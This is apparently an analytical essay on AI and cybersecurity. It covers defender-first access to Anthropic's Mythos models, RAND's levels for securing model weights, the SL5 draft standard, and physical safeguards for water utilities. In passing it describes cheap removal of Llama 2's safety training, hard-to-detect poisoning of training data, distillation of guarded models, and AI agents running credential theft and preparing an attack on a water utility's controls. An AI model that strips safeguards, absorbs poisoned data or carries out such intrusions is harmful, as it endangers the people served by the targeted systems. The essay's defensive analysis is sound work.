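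Glasswing launched almost exactly seven months before the dashboard's November update, and seven months is at the upper end of AISI's range. With that head start, maintainers patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The partners probably did much better with their own products. On this evidence, defender-first access can protect a well-staffed software company, but it cannot get the known flaws in volunteer-run code fixed before attackers catch up.

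Supporters can reply that each new model renews the defenders' head start. Anthropic has since given defenders Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, those defenders will still have a stronger one. A renewed lead helps most if AI also does some of the checking and repair, because otherwise each new model adds to the backlog of findings that people must check and fix. Anthropic says many partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release, and it plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

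Another way to shorten the queue is to drop the outside check. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects and sends the unchecked results straight to maintainers who opt in, with no 90-day deadline. Maintainers should get more reports sooner, but they have to weed out the false alarms themselves. OpenSSL may find that worthwhile, though a volunteer with an hour a week could spend all of it on findings like those Stenberg rejected.

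Reviewing the first six months when it launched the scanner, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

### Choosing who gets protected

Early access only works if it is limited, so someone has to choose who gets it. Anthropic chose roughly 50 organisations in April and about 150 more in June. The second group came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company looked for organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

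Giving the strongest AI first to organisations where an attack would affect many people is a sensible way to use a scarce resource, and it benefits others too. When a maker of widely used software fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is safer, including a dental practice too small to be chosen itself. But this does little for a town's water company that runs software written specially for it in 1998, because no one else's patch will fix that program. The company is also unlikely to get early access itself, since an attack on it would affect too few people to meet the standard that most of the chosen organisations met.

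CNA reports that since October, security teams have been able to apply to a programme with three levels of access, each with its own checks. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and is open to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. The second adds authorised attacks to test a client's systems, and only organisations may apply. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group of organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government vet each member of this group together.

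OpenAI unveiled its own programme, Daybreak, in May 2026, the same month Microsoft unveiled its flaw-hunting system MDASH, according to CyberScoop. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it kept the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers and gave the public a version that refuses advanced requests. It said it would use Daybreak to widen access and relax some restrictions.

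Critics object that these companies are making decisions that would normally belong to a public authority. A company can favour its customers or partners that bring good publicity, and applicants it rejects have no obvious way to appeal. Involving the US government partly answers this objection for Americans but strengthens it for people elsewhere. A hospital in Brazil, for example, might reasonably worry about relying on a tool whose most capable version is available only with a foreign government's approval.

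The objection is a good argument for published criteria, an appeals process and a say for other governments, but a weaker one against early access itself. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, the water company could have used it, but so could anyone who wanted to attack the company, and they would probably have had more skill and time. Keeping the model from everyone would have treated defenders equally but left them unprepared for the next comparable model.

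A partial solution is to share the model's results more widely than the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which business customers point the model at their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. They cannot instruct the model directly, so they cannot ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security firms to put the model inside products that hospitals and utilities already use. This could reach thousands of organisations that would never pass the strictest vetting. Sharing results still carries some risk, because an attacker could copy an open-source library, present it as their own code and receive a list of its flaws.

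The hardest people to reach are the volunteers who maintain code that much other software depends on. OSS Scanner is free for them, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic intends it for established projects whose teams can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time to investigate more. A neglected library like the one in the invented example would not meet that standard. Its maintainer needs someone to check the reports and write the patches, which early access to a better model does not provide by itself.

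## The case for protecting AI developers first

A thief who copied a model's weights would end the defenders' head start at once, and nobody could take the copy back. Some researchers therefore want scarce money and security talent to go to the companies and data centres that hold the most capable models before they go to fixing old software in hospitals and water plants.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a model's weights are the main target for thieves. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. They also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but they may be able to work that out from the weights.

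Someone who stole a model's weights could soon remove the developer's safeguards. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish describes how his group at Palisade Research removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

An intruder who can only use a model does less lasting harm than one who copies its weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had accessed the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, cutting off their access would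 not have stopped them from using the models.

### Ladish and Heim's argument

Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had made the case for protecting developers in 2022. They expected governments to try to steal the technology behind artificial general intelligence once those governments believed it was strategically important, even if that belief was mistaken. Good security would reduce the risk that theft puts powerful AI in the hands of people less careful than its developers, and the risk that fear of losing a lead pushes the developers to hurry.

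They also thought developers had to start working on security early. An AI company relies on an enormous amount of hardware and software, and on employees whom attackers can deceive. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$, which may have consisted largely of teenagers, broke into the chip designer Nvidia by tricking people. Ladish's talk describes a more serious attack by a state, in which Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter by first breaking into its less secure contractors.

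These cases show that rich organisations can lose secrets they have strong reasons to protect. Stolen model weights may be even more useful than stolen aircraft designs, because a country needs only suitable computers to use the weights but would still have to build a factory to make the aircraft.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND then defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop. Ladish describes them roughly as follows:

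| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals making random attempts |
| 2 | Criminals looking for any easy target, for example with ransomware or mass phishing |
| 3 | Well-resourced groups that do not work for a state, such as Lapsus$ |
| 4 | Weaker states, or a leading state that has more important targets |
| 5 | The most capable states, when stealing this model is a top priority |

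The SL5 Task Force is working out what the fifth level would require. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, and who may spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

To resist such an attacker, the developer would build and run its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single facility. The computers there would run only code that staff had tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on the outgoing connection would restrict how fast data could leave, even if every other defence failed.

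This limit works because weights are much larger than answers. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte per second. A thousand-word answer is about six kilobytes, so the connection can carry more than 150 answers every second, but copying the weights would take 23 days, during which defenders could notice the theft. The limit would also hinder legitimate work. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, and according to the draft, training one model across several sites may become infeasible.

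The buildings would follow the standards for rooms in which American intelligence staff handle secret material, including shielding against stray radio signals. Staff would be interviewed and monitored, and nobody would work alone in the most sensitive areas. The weights would remain encrypted except inside the AI chips. The task force wants developers to start now partly because current chips do not fully meet the requirements and manufacturers need years to change a design.

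Tampering may be harder to prevent than theft. An attacker could hide harmful examples in data a developer gets from outside, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defences cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attempt. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

The draft is mainly meant for a company that uses AI to automate its own AI research, whose most valuable model may be one it never sells. A model on an isolated network can't serve customers over the internet, so models for customers would have to run elsewhere, with weaker protection. That limits what level 5 could have done for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic wanted outside organisations to use.

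Ladish cites RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research could take up to five years, which would end in 2029 if counted from 2024. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to activate level 5 within six months of deciding to. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, whose head co-leads the task force, considers it likely that AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches that level.

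The cost is even less certain. Ladish guesses that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but says he has no well-calibrated estimate. If he is roughly right, a company that paid for it alone would fall behind its rivals. He therefore thinks governments will have to get involved.

### Where developers stand

In early 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly level 3.

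Anthropic's account is consistent with these judgements. The company designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. They do not cover states that use chains of unknown flaws, or insiders with sophisticated means. The company says no leading AI developer meets the higher standard needed to stop these attackers. The claim about its rivals may be self-serving, but Anthropic has little reason to understate its own security.

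Anthropic's August report lists ten controls, such as limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. The report withholds the caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot tell how well those six work. Anthropic nevertheless recommends security level 4 for the whole industry, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, told the Financial Times that neither company had quite reached level 3. Reaching a higher level would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access. She warned that this would slow the companies down and have a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. In reply, Anthropic accepted that it must invest more in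 defending against advanced state attackers, and OpenAI said it prioritises the security of its models and protects them in several layers, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

Even staying at level 3 will become harder, because RAND defines the levels by the attackers they stop, and AI is making ordinary criminals more capable. Anthropic also expects theft to become more tempting as it closes other routes to its models, for example by checking customers more strictly. Defender-first access may have the same effect, since a government that cannot buy the strongest model has more reason to steal it.

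### Chaver's argument from neglect

Abbey Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving, has argued in a personal capacity that too few people work on protecting AI developers. She thinks securing critical infrastructure is important but already has relatively good funding, talent and public attention. She would rather the next skilled person worked on a shortlist of neglected problems in AI companies and data centres, starting with the security of model weights and algorithms.

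She estimates that 30–40 people help secure weights and algorithms, 150–200 help secure critical infrastructure, and another 120–150 help secure code written by AI. About 120 people have made significant progress on the problems on her shortlist, which she thinks is equivalent to only 40–60 people working full-time.

Chaver calls her investigation relatively shallow. She listed organisations and guessed how many people at each worked on relevant projects, so she probably missed independent and secret work. Her count for weights looks especially doubtful. The SL5 Task Force had about 100 people in its technical group in March 2026, and Ladish said in 2024 that Anthropic alone had a few dozen security staff and planned to double that soon. Many of these people may fall outside her definition or contribute only a few hours, but a modest change in whom she counts could close the gap.

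A handful of companies develop the most capable models, while critical infrastructure includes many thousands of hospitals, water companies and power stations. Relative to the number of targets, infrastructure could easily be the more neglected. Chaver's conclusion therefore also depends on one stolen model being able to endanger all those places at once. This is plausible if the model finds and exploits flaws far better than anything attackers already have, but much less so if it is only slightly better.

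Events in autumn 2026 supported half of her argument. Companies and governments paid more attention to flaws in important software, as she expected. But by November maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, so there were still far too few people to fix flaws, though no longer too few to find them. The December report, if accurate, supports her claim that developers are also underprotected. Such a theft had also become more dangerous since GPT-6 Astra arrived.

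Chaver thinks the main shortage is of experienced people, such as engineers who have secured large data centres or worked in national security. Few of them would otherwise be helping a volunteer maintain an image library, so they may do the most good at an AI developer or on the task force. Charitable donations, however, probably do more good when given to the volunteer than to a company that can already raise billions.

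### Concentrated power and first strikes

Chaver mentions two ways in which better security could do harm. It might concentrate power, or it might provoke a pre-emptive attack.

Level 5 would leave a small, vetted group with access to what may be the most powerful technology in the world. Under the draft standard, the most trusted employees would also accept restrictions that apply after they leave, which could discourage them from speaking about abuses. Government help might make these problems worse, but Ladish considers it necessary because states have the best attackers to test defences and can screen staff more thoroughly than companies can. He worries about a government gaining sole control of the technology, and wants a partnership with ways to hold the government to account.

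Some security measures restrain insiders as well as outside attackers. If two people must approve any access to the weights, an executive cannot secretly take them alone. Anthropic recommends protection even against a company's own chief executive. These measures don't restrain leaders who act together, so outsiders also need a way to see what the company is doing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. An isolated network makes this less convenient, but a developer could vet the evaluators and let them work inside it.

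Good security could increase the danger of a first strike, because theft and spying can make a rival feel safer. A government that can steal its competitor's models will not fall far behind, and one that can spy may learn that the competitor is less advanced than it feared. Without either, a government might sabotage or bomb a data centre before the other side gains a decisive advantage. Thiergart and colleagues also expect states to have strong incentives either to acquire AI that would give them such an advantage or to stop rivals from having it.

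In September 2026, China's intelligence chief Chen Yixin named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to his country's critical infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not claim that anyone had used them against China. His remarks are evidence of concern, but very little evidence of whether China would consider an attack.

Weak security has similar dangers. Attackers who can steal a model may also be able to sabotage it, and each theft gives another government a weapon that its neighbours may fear. Nobody can estimate these risks well enough to show that developers should leave themselves exposed. The objection is a better argument for adding inspections than for weakening security. Chaver's shortlist includes ways to verify what a data centre is computing, which could one day reassure a rival without giving it the model's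 weights.

### Catching up without stealing

If an open-weight model will match a guarded one within months, protecting the guarded model's weights preserves its lead for only those months, though defenders need that time for patching. Rivals can also shorten the lead without stealing the weights, through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers also buy records of other people's conversations with American models, which is difficult to stop.

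Anthropic tries to make such records less useful by shortening the reasoning that customers see, though it describes these defences as "not yet highly robust". Weight security protects a model best when the developer uses the model only internally, because outsiders then have no answers to copy.

Methods can leak as well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the know-how behind a model. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although the risk was not immediate or widespread. A mathematical discovery may fit on a few pages, so limiting outgoing data would not stop someone from stealing it.

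### The software developers share with everyone else

AI companies also rely on the software that makes everyone else insecure, including the Linux kernel. Their suppliers are another weakness, as became clear when contractors gained access to Mythos Preview. A developer could spend heavily on securing its own buildings and still have its model weights stolen through a flaw in someone else's software.

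The task force proposes putting as little software as possible in the weight enclaves and encrypting the links between sites twice, with devices from different suppliers, so that one faulty device does not expose the data. Having so little software also makes an enclave a good candidate for formal verification, which its owner can afford. Chaver lists verification experts among the people she hopes to recruit. If an AI company paid them to prove a small operating system or an encryption device correct, and published the result, power stations could use it too.

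## The case for keeping essential services running after a breach

Even a power station with a proven encryption device can let in an intruder who has stolen an engineer's password. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, assume that any network targeted by a skilled and determined attacker "can and will be penetrated". They want to prevent an intruder who gets in from causing a disaster.

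Steffenson, who manages the laboratory's research on cyber sabotage, made the case again in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, after Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos Preview could do. He argues that for thirty years defenders have caught up with attackers' new methods only because the gap stayed small enough to close, and that AI may now widen it too quickly. Meanwhile, companies have connected power grids, water systems and hospitals to networks for efficiency and have put off paying to secure them.

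Steffenson would keep ordinary defences but stop relying on them for functions that must not fail. Engineers would redesign those functions so that even a successful attack does only limited damage. He thinks this is becoming better value because a redesign is paid for once, while the cost of monitoring and responding to attacks keeps rising. He gives no figures for this, and the laboratory licenses its method to companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the advice is older than the current alarm about AI. *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due* (Buntz, 2018) discussed a similar recommendation by the laboratory's Andy Bochman to use analogue safeguards.

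### Why industrial equipment is hard to patch

A small, sturdy computer called a controller usually operates a pump or valve from a nearby cabinet. Staff watch the controllers and send them commands from a screen elsewhere. A controller may do the same job for decades, and its owner has little reason to touch it while the water flows. Installing a patch can mean sending somebody to the site, stopping the pump and testing that everything still works.

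Often there is no patch to install. Virginia Wright, who runs the laboratory's programme on this kind of engineering, told a congressional subcommittee that many water utilities rely on old controllers with default or unchangeable passwords (*Testimony of Virginia Wright*, 2026). The manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates, and the installer may have stopped supporting the equipment. Wright counts about 170,000 public water and wastewater systems in the United States, and the smaller ones often have no security staff.

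Attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 exploited this weakness. According to the FBI's account, which Roxey relays in *Read the Gauge, Not the Screen*, the attackers found two old models of controller on the open internet, logged in, changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords, which locked the owners out. IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems* points instead to a known flaw in the manufacturer's controllers. On either account, the owners had no patch to install, so a better AI model for finding flaws would not have helped them. They could only replace the controllers or disconnect them from the internet.

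### The Idaho method

The laboratory calls its method consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, set out four phases:

1. The owner lists the worst things an attacker could do, assuming that the attacker already has every password and understands the equipment. The team scores each outcome 0, 1, 3 or 5 on measures such as the area affected, the length of the outage, the danger to life and the cost.
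2. The team maps the systems that each of the worst outcomes would involve, and notes what the owner trusts without checking.
3. The team plans the attack as an attacker would, including the information and equipment it would require.
4. Engineers look for a change that makes the outcome impossible to cause by computer alone. If they can't find one, or it costs too much, they make the attack harder to carry out, easier to notice or quicker to recover from.

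Freeman and colleagues deliberately leave the likelihood of an attack out of the first phase. This is useful while AI is changing what attackers can do, because nobody has to predict what next year's models will be capable of. But an owner cannot use the scores to decide how much to spend on protecting against a terrible but very unlikely event. They consider the difficulty of each attack only later, when the owner decides which changes to make first.

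### A pump station

The *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) teaches cyber-informed engineering with an invented water utility, whose pump stations raise the pressure so that water reaches distant or hilly areas. Staff drive one to two hours to the remotest stations, so the utility wants a cloud service that lets them control the pumps from anywhere. The supplier passes the usual security checks, but the engineers still assume that an attacker gets through.

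In the worst outcome the team considers, the attacker destroys the pumps by switching them on and off too quickly. Lampe and Wright (2024), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides*, put the resulting outage at 18 months. The utility could accept losing the station for less than a day, but not losing the equipment. The attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker breaks into the cloud service or steals a password for it.
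2. They find the command that starts and stops a pump.
3. They send it repeatedly.
4. The controller at the station passes each command to the pump.
5. The rapid switching damages the pump.

The utility could try to stop the first step with stronger passwords and constant monitoring, but these would have to work against every future attacker. It is cheaper to stop the attack between the fourth and fifth steps. *A National Secure-by-Design Strategy* (Wright, Bochman and Ohrt, 2023) suggests fitting a $50 analogue time-delay relay, a switch that makes the pump wait before restarting. The relay has no software or network connection, so no command from the cloud can shorten the wait.

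The designers also considered a networked drive that varies the pump's speed, but they use a plain switch because this station only needs its pump on or off. The switch rules out an attack that Freeman and colleagues describe, in which the attacker rewrites a drive setting that keeps the motor away from speeds at which it vibrates dangerously.

An attacker could still turn the pumps off and leave them off. The utility would then send staff to run the station by hand, which it has a contract to do for up to two weeks. The relay therefore turns a possible 18-month outage into a period of costly manual operation. The full cost is more than $50, because somebody has to do the analysis and every station needs a relay. The laboratory also chose an example with a cheap solution, and other disasters may not have one.

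Idaho asks utilities to do this analysis when they apply for public money to build or upgrade, which is when changes are cheapest. Wright reports that 66% of projects in the state's main water fund committed to using the method for 2026, and 85% for 2027. These commitments do not yet show that the method has prevented any damage.

### What other measures limit

Other physical limits work like the relay. Freeman and colleagues suggest a float switch that cuts a pump's power when a tank is full, even if the controller is signalling the pump to run. Float switches are designed to prevent overflows like those of January 2024, when a Russian group got into the controls of water utilities in three Texas towns and tanks spilled tens of thousands of gallons. Some controllers also have a physical switch that blocks remote reprogramming, and Roxey says the only expense is a visit to the site.

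Physical limits prevent the worst outcome but don't ensure good service. WaterWorld's *Cybersecurity for small water systems* gives the example of a pipe too narrow to deliver a dangerous amount of lye, a water treatment chemical. An attacker could still set the wrong dose, though not a dangerous one.

Dividing a network limits how far an intruder can spread. If the pumps and the accounts department are on separate networks, a clerk who opens a malicious email does not give the sender a route to the pumps. In early 2026, an intruder used commercial AI tools inside the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Wright, citing the security firm Dragos, says the AI on its own identified a gateway to the control system as a valuable target and prepared an attack on it. The attempts failed, and the intruder never reached the controls. This is a single case, and a better model might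 have succeeded.

Owners may also believe that a network is separate when it isn't. *Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on cyber-informed engineering, attributes this to the spread of mobile, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections. A water tower with its own mobile connection, for example, may not appear on the office's list of equipment.

A one-way data link is stricter. It can be an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the pump station and only a receiver at the office, so staff can see the pressure readings but nobody can send a command back through the fibre. The link would not suit the invented utility, which wants remote control as well as monitoring.

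Offline backups and rehearsed recovery limit how long an outage lasts. A plant's owner keeps copies of the controllers' programs where no network can reach them, and staff practise reinstalling them. Roxey warns that a copy made after the attacker got in may contain the attacker's changes. One organisation discovered such changes because the programs at several of its plants no longer matched. A town with one plant has no other plant's programs to compare with its own, so it needs a copy it knows the attacker hasn't changed.

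### Minnesota, July 2026

Manual operation has worked in practice. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). The water plant in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, shut down, and the city asked residents to use less water. CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant* reports that the plant was running again just under two hours after the city announced the outage. In Plymouth, staff disconnected equipment at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations and ran the sites by hand.

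WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* adds that most of the affected utilities stayed in operation by switching to manual control, and that nine systems in Michigan also maintained safe service after attacks. Braham does not seem to have published the cost of the attack, but two hours of work by its own crew probably wasn't expensive.

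These attacks mostly locked operators out, which is easier to survive than damaged pumps. But Roxey reports that an attack in Clayton County, Georgia, where the water authority supplies about 300,000 people, lowered the water pressure so far that the authority told residents to boil their water as a precaution. It lifted the advice after tests.

Recovery takes much longer when an organisation has to rebuild its computers. Maersk, for example, needed ten days after NotPetya. The company survived, but a hospital or a water plant could not safely stop for that long.

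### When manual control fails

Roxey, who is writing security guidance for water utilities, thinks the utilities rely too readily on manual control. At one victim of the 2026 attacks, the FBI found that the intruder had disabled safety shutdowns and alarms and falsified the readings on the screens. Operators would investigate a blank screen, but if the pressure reading looks normal, they may make a dangerous situation worse by operating equipment by hand.

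Roxey's remedy is for staff to regularly compare the screen with a gauge on the pipe. The gauge is cheap, but someone has to visit the site to read it, and many utilities bought remote-control systems to avoid those visits.

The ability to run a plant by hand may also disappear. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing water systems against cyber-threats* calls the ease of returning to manual control "only a temporary advantage", because it comes from old analogue equipment that utilities are replacing. The staff who remember how to use that equipment will also retire. The invented utility assumes that its workers will stay familiar with manual operation after automation. Wright recommends a "Day without Automation" exercise, in which a utility assesses whether it could cope without its digital systems. The exercise would reveal lost skills, but a utility would still have to pay for regular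 practice to maintain them.

### The cost of running disconnected

Suppose the utility has six remote stations in different directions, and each needs a daily visit with a three-hour round trip. Driving alone takes 18 hours a day, more than two full working days. The utility could manage this for two weeks, but governments are asking for longer.

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative asking infrastructure operators to prepare for a conflict in which their internet and suppliers are unreliable and attackers are already inside their systems. The agency says operators should be able to run in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Australia's target is up to three months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection Playbook for Critical Infrastructure*. It also reports that Richard Forno,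 a cybersecurity academic, objects that infrastructure able to run well while disconnected is extremely expensive to build. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) notes that the American guidance is not binding, so operators may decide not to spend the money.

Neither CISA nor Steffenson proposes disconnecting everything permanently, and the expense is a good reason not to. A utility can stay connected in normal times and pay for extra staff only in an emergency. Physical limits can even make connection more attractive. The hypothetical utility, for example, delayed buying its cloud service until it found the relay, then bought the service and saved on labour.

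Much of the economy has no manual mode. A worker can start a pump by hand, but a bank can't process millions of card payments on paper. Power supply is also hard to maintain manually. Freeman and colleagues point out that some automatic systems respond to faults faster than people could, and that a gas-fired power station depends on a pipeline that another company may own. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) accepts that complete isolation may not be feasible for organisations that depend on the internet or have widely scattered sites.

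Such organisations can still ask which losses would take months to repair. For a bank, one such loss would be its record of who owns what. An offline copy that staff have practised restoring would let the bank reopen with most customers' balances intact, although it would not keep card payments working during an attack.

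## The case against treating AI as a security emergency

Rewriting code, proving it correct and guarding AI developers all take money and skilled people away from other work. Sceptics doubt that the danger from AI justifies this, and their strongest argument rests on how past attacks happened. Finding a flaw does no harm by itself, and attackers never use most flaws. Most intruders get in with stolen passwords or through weaknesses that already have a fix, so owners can stop them with measures that security staff have recommended for years. Many of the people who warn of worse attacks also sell protection against them. On this view, a dental practice should install its updates, keep backups and require two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), as it should have done before anyone worried about AI.

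Different people hold different parts of this case. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck thinks that for now the strongest models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. An unsigned editorial in the Times Leader finds little evidence that criminals using AI have had widespread success. It still calls on Congress to pay for protecting critical infrastructure while defenders have the advantage, so it does not share the sceptics' conclusion. The view that ordinary measures will be enough comes partly from practical experience and partly from online debate, such as the Reddit discussion that The Daily Dot describes. Schneier's narrower complaint is about Anthropic's data and publicity.

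### How few flaws attackers use

The sceptics' main figure comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Google's researchers checked flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026 for signs that attackers had used them. They found such signs for only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Monthly disclosures meanwhile more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

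The number of flaws attackers exploited also rose, though zero-days rose less than the rest. The monthly averages below are from ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

| Flaws that attackers used | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All, per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days, per month | 8 | 11 |
| Rated high-risk by Google, total for the period | 28 | 75 |

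Google thinks most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, perhaps because AI helps attackers study patches and announcements. This supports the sceptics' case, since owners who have installed the patch are safe from such attacks.

Zero-days are also mostly a tool of spies. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They linked only nine of the 90 to criminals seeking money, and two of those nine to ransomware. One flaw can still reach many victims, as in 2025, when an extortion group used flaws in Oracle's business software weeks before a patch existed, then emailed executives at many companies. But the yearly totals have not surged, and attacks on browsers fell to a historic low, which Charrier and colleagues take as a sign that hardening works. They add that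 attackers may also have become better at hiding.

The figure of 0.23% is less reassuring than it looks. It is low partly because defenders now find many more flaws, but the harm depends on how many flaws attackers use, and that number rose by about 70%. Attackers' use of flaws that Google rates high-risk rose about fourfold per month. The percentage will probably also grow as attackers turn to recently disclosed flaws. In the first half of 2026, the median flaw took 80 days from publication to reach VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, and many flaws disclosed in July and August had not had that long.

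VulnCheck's count shows a much smaller increase. It found nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, compared with 884 in all of 2025 according to longform.social (2026), so the rate rose by at most 13%. The share that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. CyberScoop reports that VulnCheck also found AI-discovered flaws were no more likely than others to be exploited. Some of the growth came before the strongest models existed. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers used in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

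Attackers used 22 zero-days in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The other seven months averaged nine or ten. The August figure should worry sceptics most, but Google warns that one campaign or batch of disclosures can move such small monthly counts, so the rise could be the start of a surge or due to chance.

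### Passwords, ransomware and losses

Many intruders don't need a software flaw. Stolen or misused identities, such as passwords and access keys, played a part in 83% of the incidents covered by Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*. The report covers cloud computing, so the share may differ in factories or water plants. But in the FBI's account of the summer attacks on American water systems, the intruders also simply logged in.

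In the second quarter of 2026, Google's incident-response company Mandiant investigated an attacker who had used an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The agents looked for weak systems, fixed their own technical problems and obtained thousands of credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). None of the methods was new, and two-factor authentication would have made many of the stolen passwords less useful. The sceptics are therefore probably right about which defences to buy first, but attacks using old methods can still become much more common when they take less time and effort.

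Known losses so far support the sceptics. NotPetya did its damage long before AI agents, and ransomware gangs have rarely needed zero-days. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Mandiant handled several thefts in 2026 in which intruders ran AI models on a victim's cloud account, with the largest bills reaching $1 million. That would ruin a small firm, but it is less than a thousandth of NotPetya's direct cost.

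Losses are a slow and incomplete measure, however. Victims often don't report them, thieves may use stolen card details months later, and documents taken by a foreign government are hard to value. Total losses also don't show how much AI contributed, because a criminal who used it to improve a scam email leaves much the same damage as one who wrote the email unaided.

### Who profits from alarm

Some of the people warning about AI and security have a commercial interest in the issue. In April 2026 Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, warned of a "critical window of risk" while companies use AI to harden their software. His article, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, appeared beside an offer of Mandiant's services. In a Federal News Network commentary, Jeffrey Martin, an executive at Xint.io, called for mandatory security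 testing of software that runs critical infrastructure. His own team finds flaws in such software. AI developers also have an interest, because alarm among security experts makes their models look capable. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell products that find flaws.

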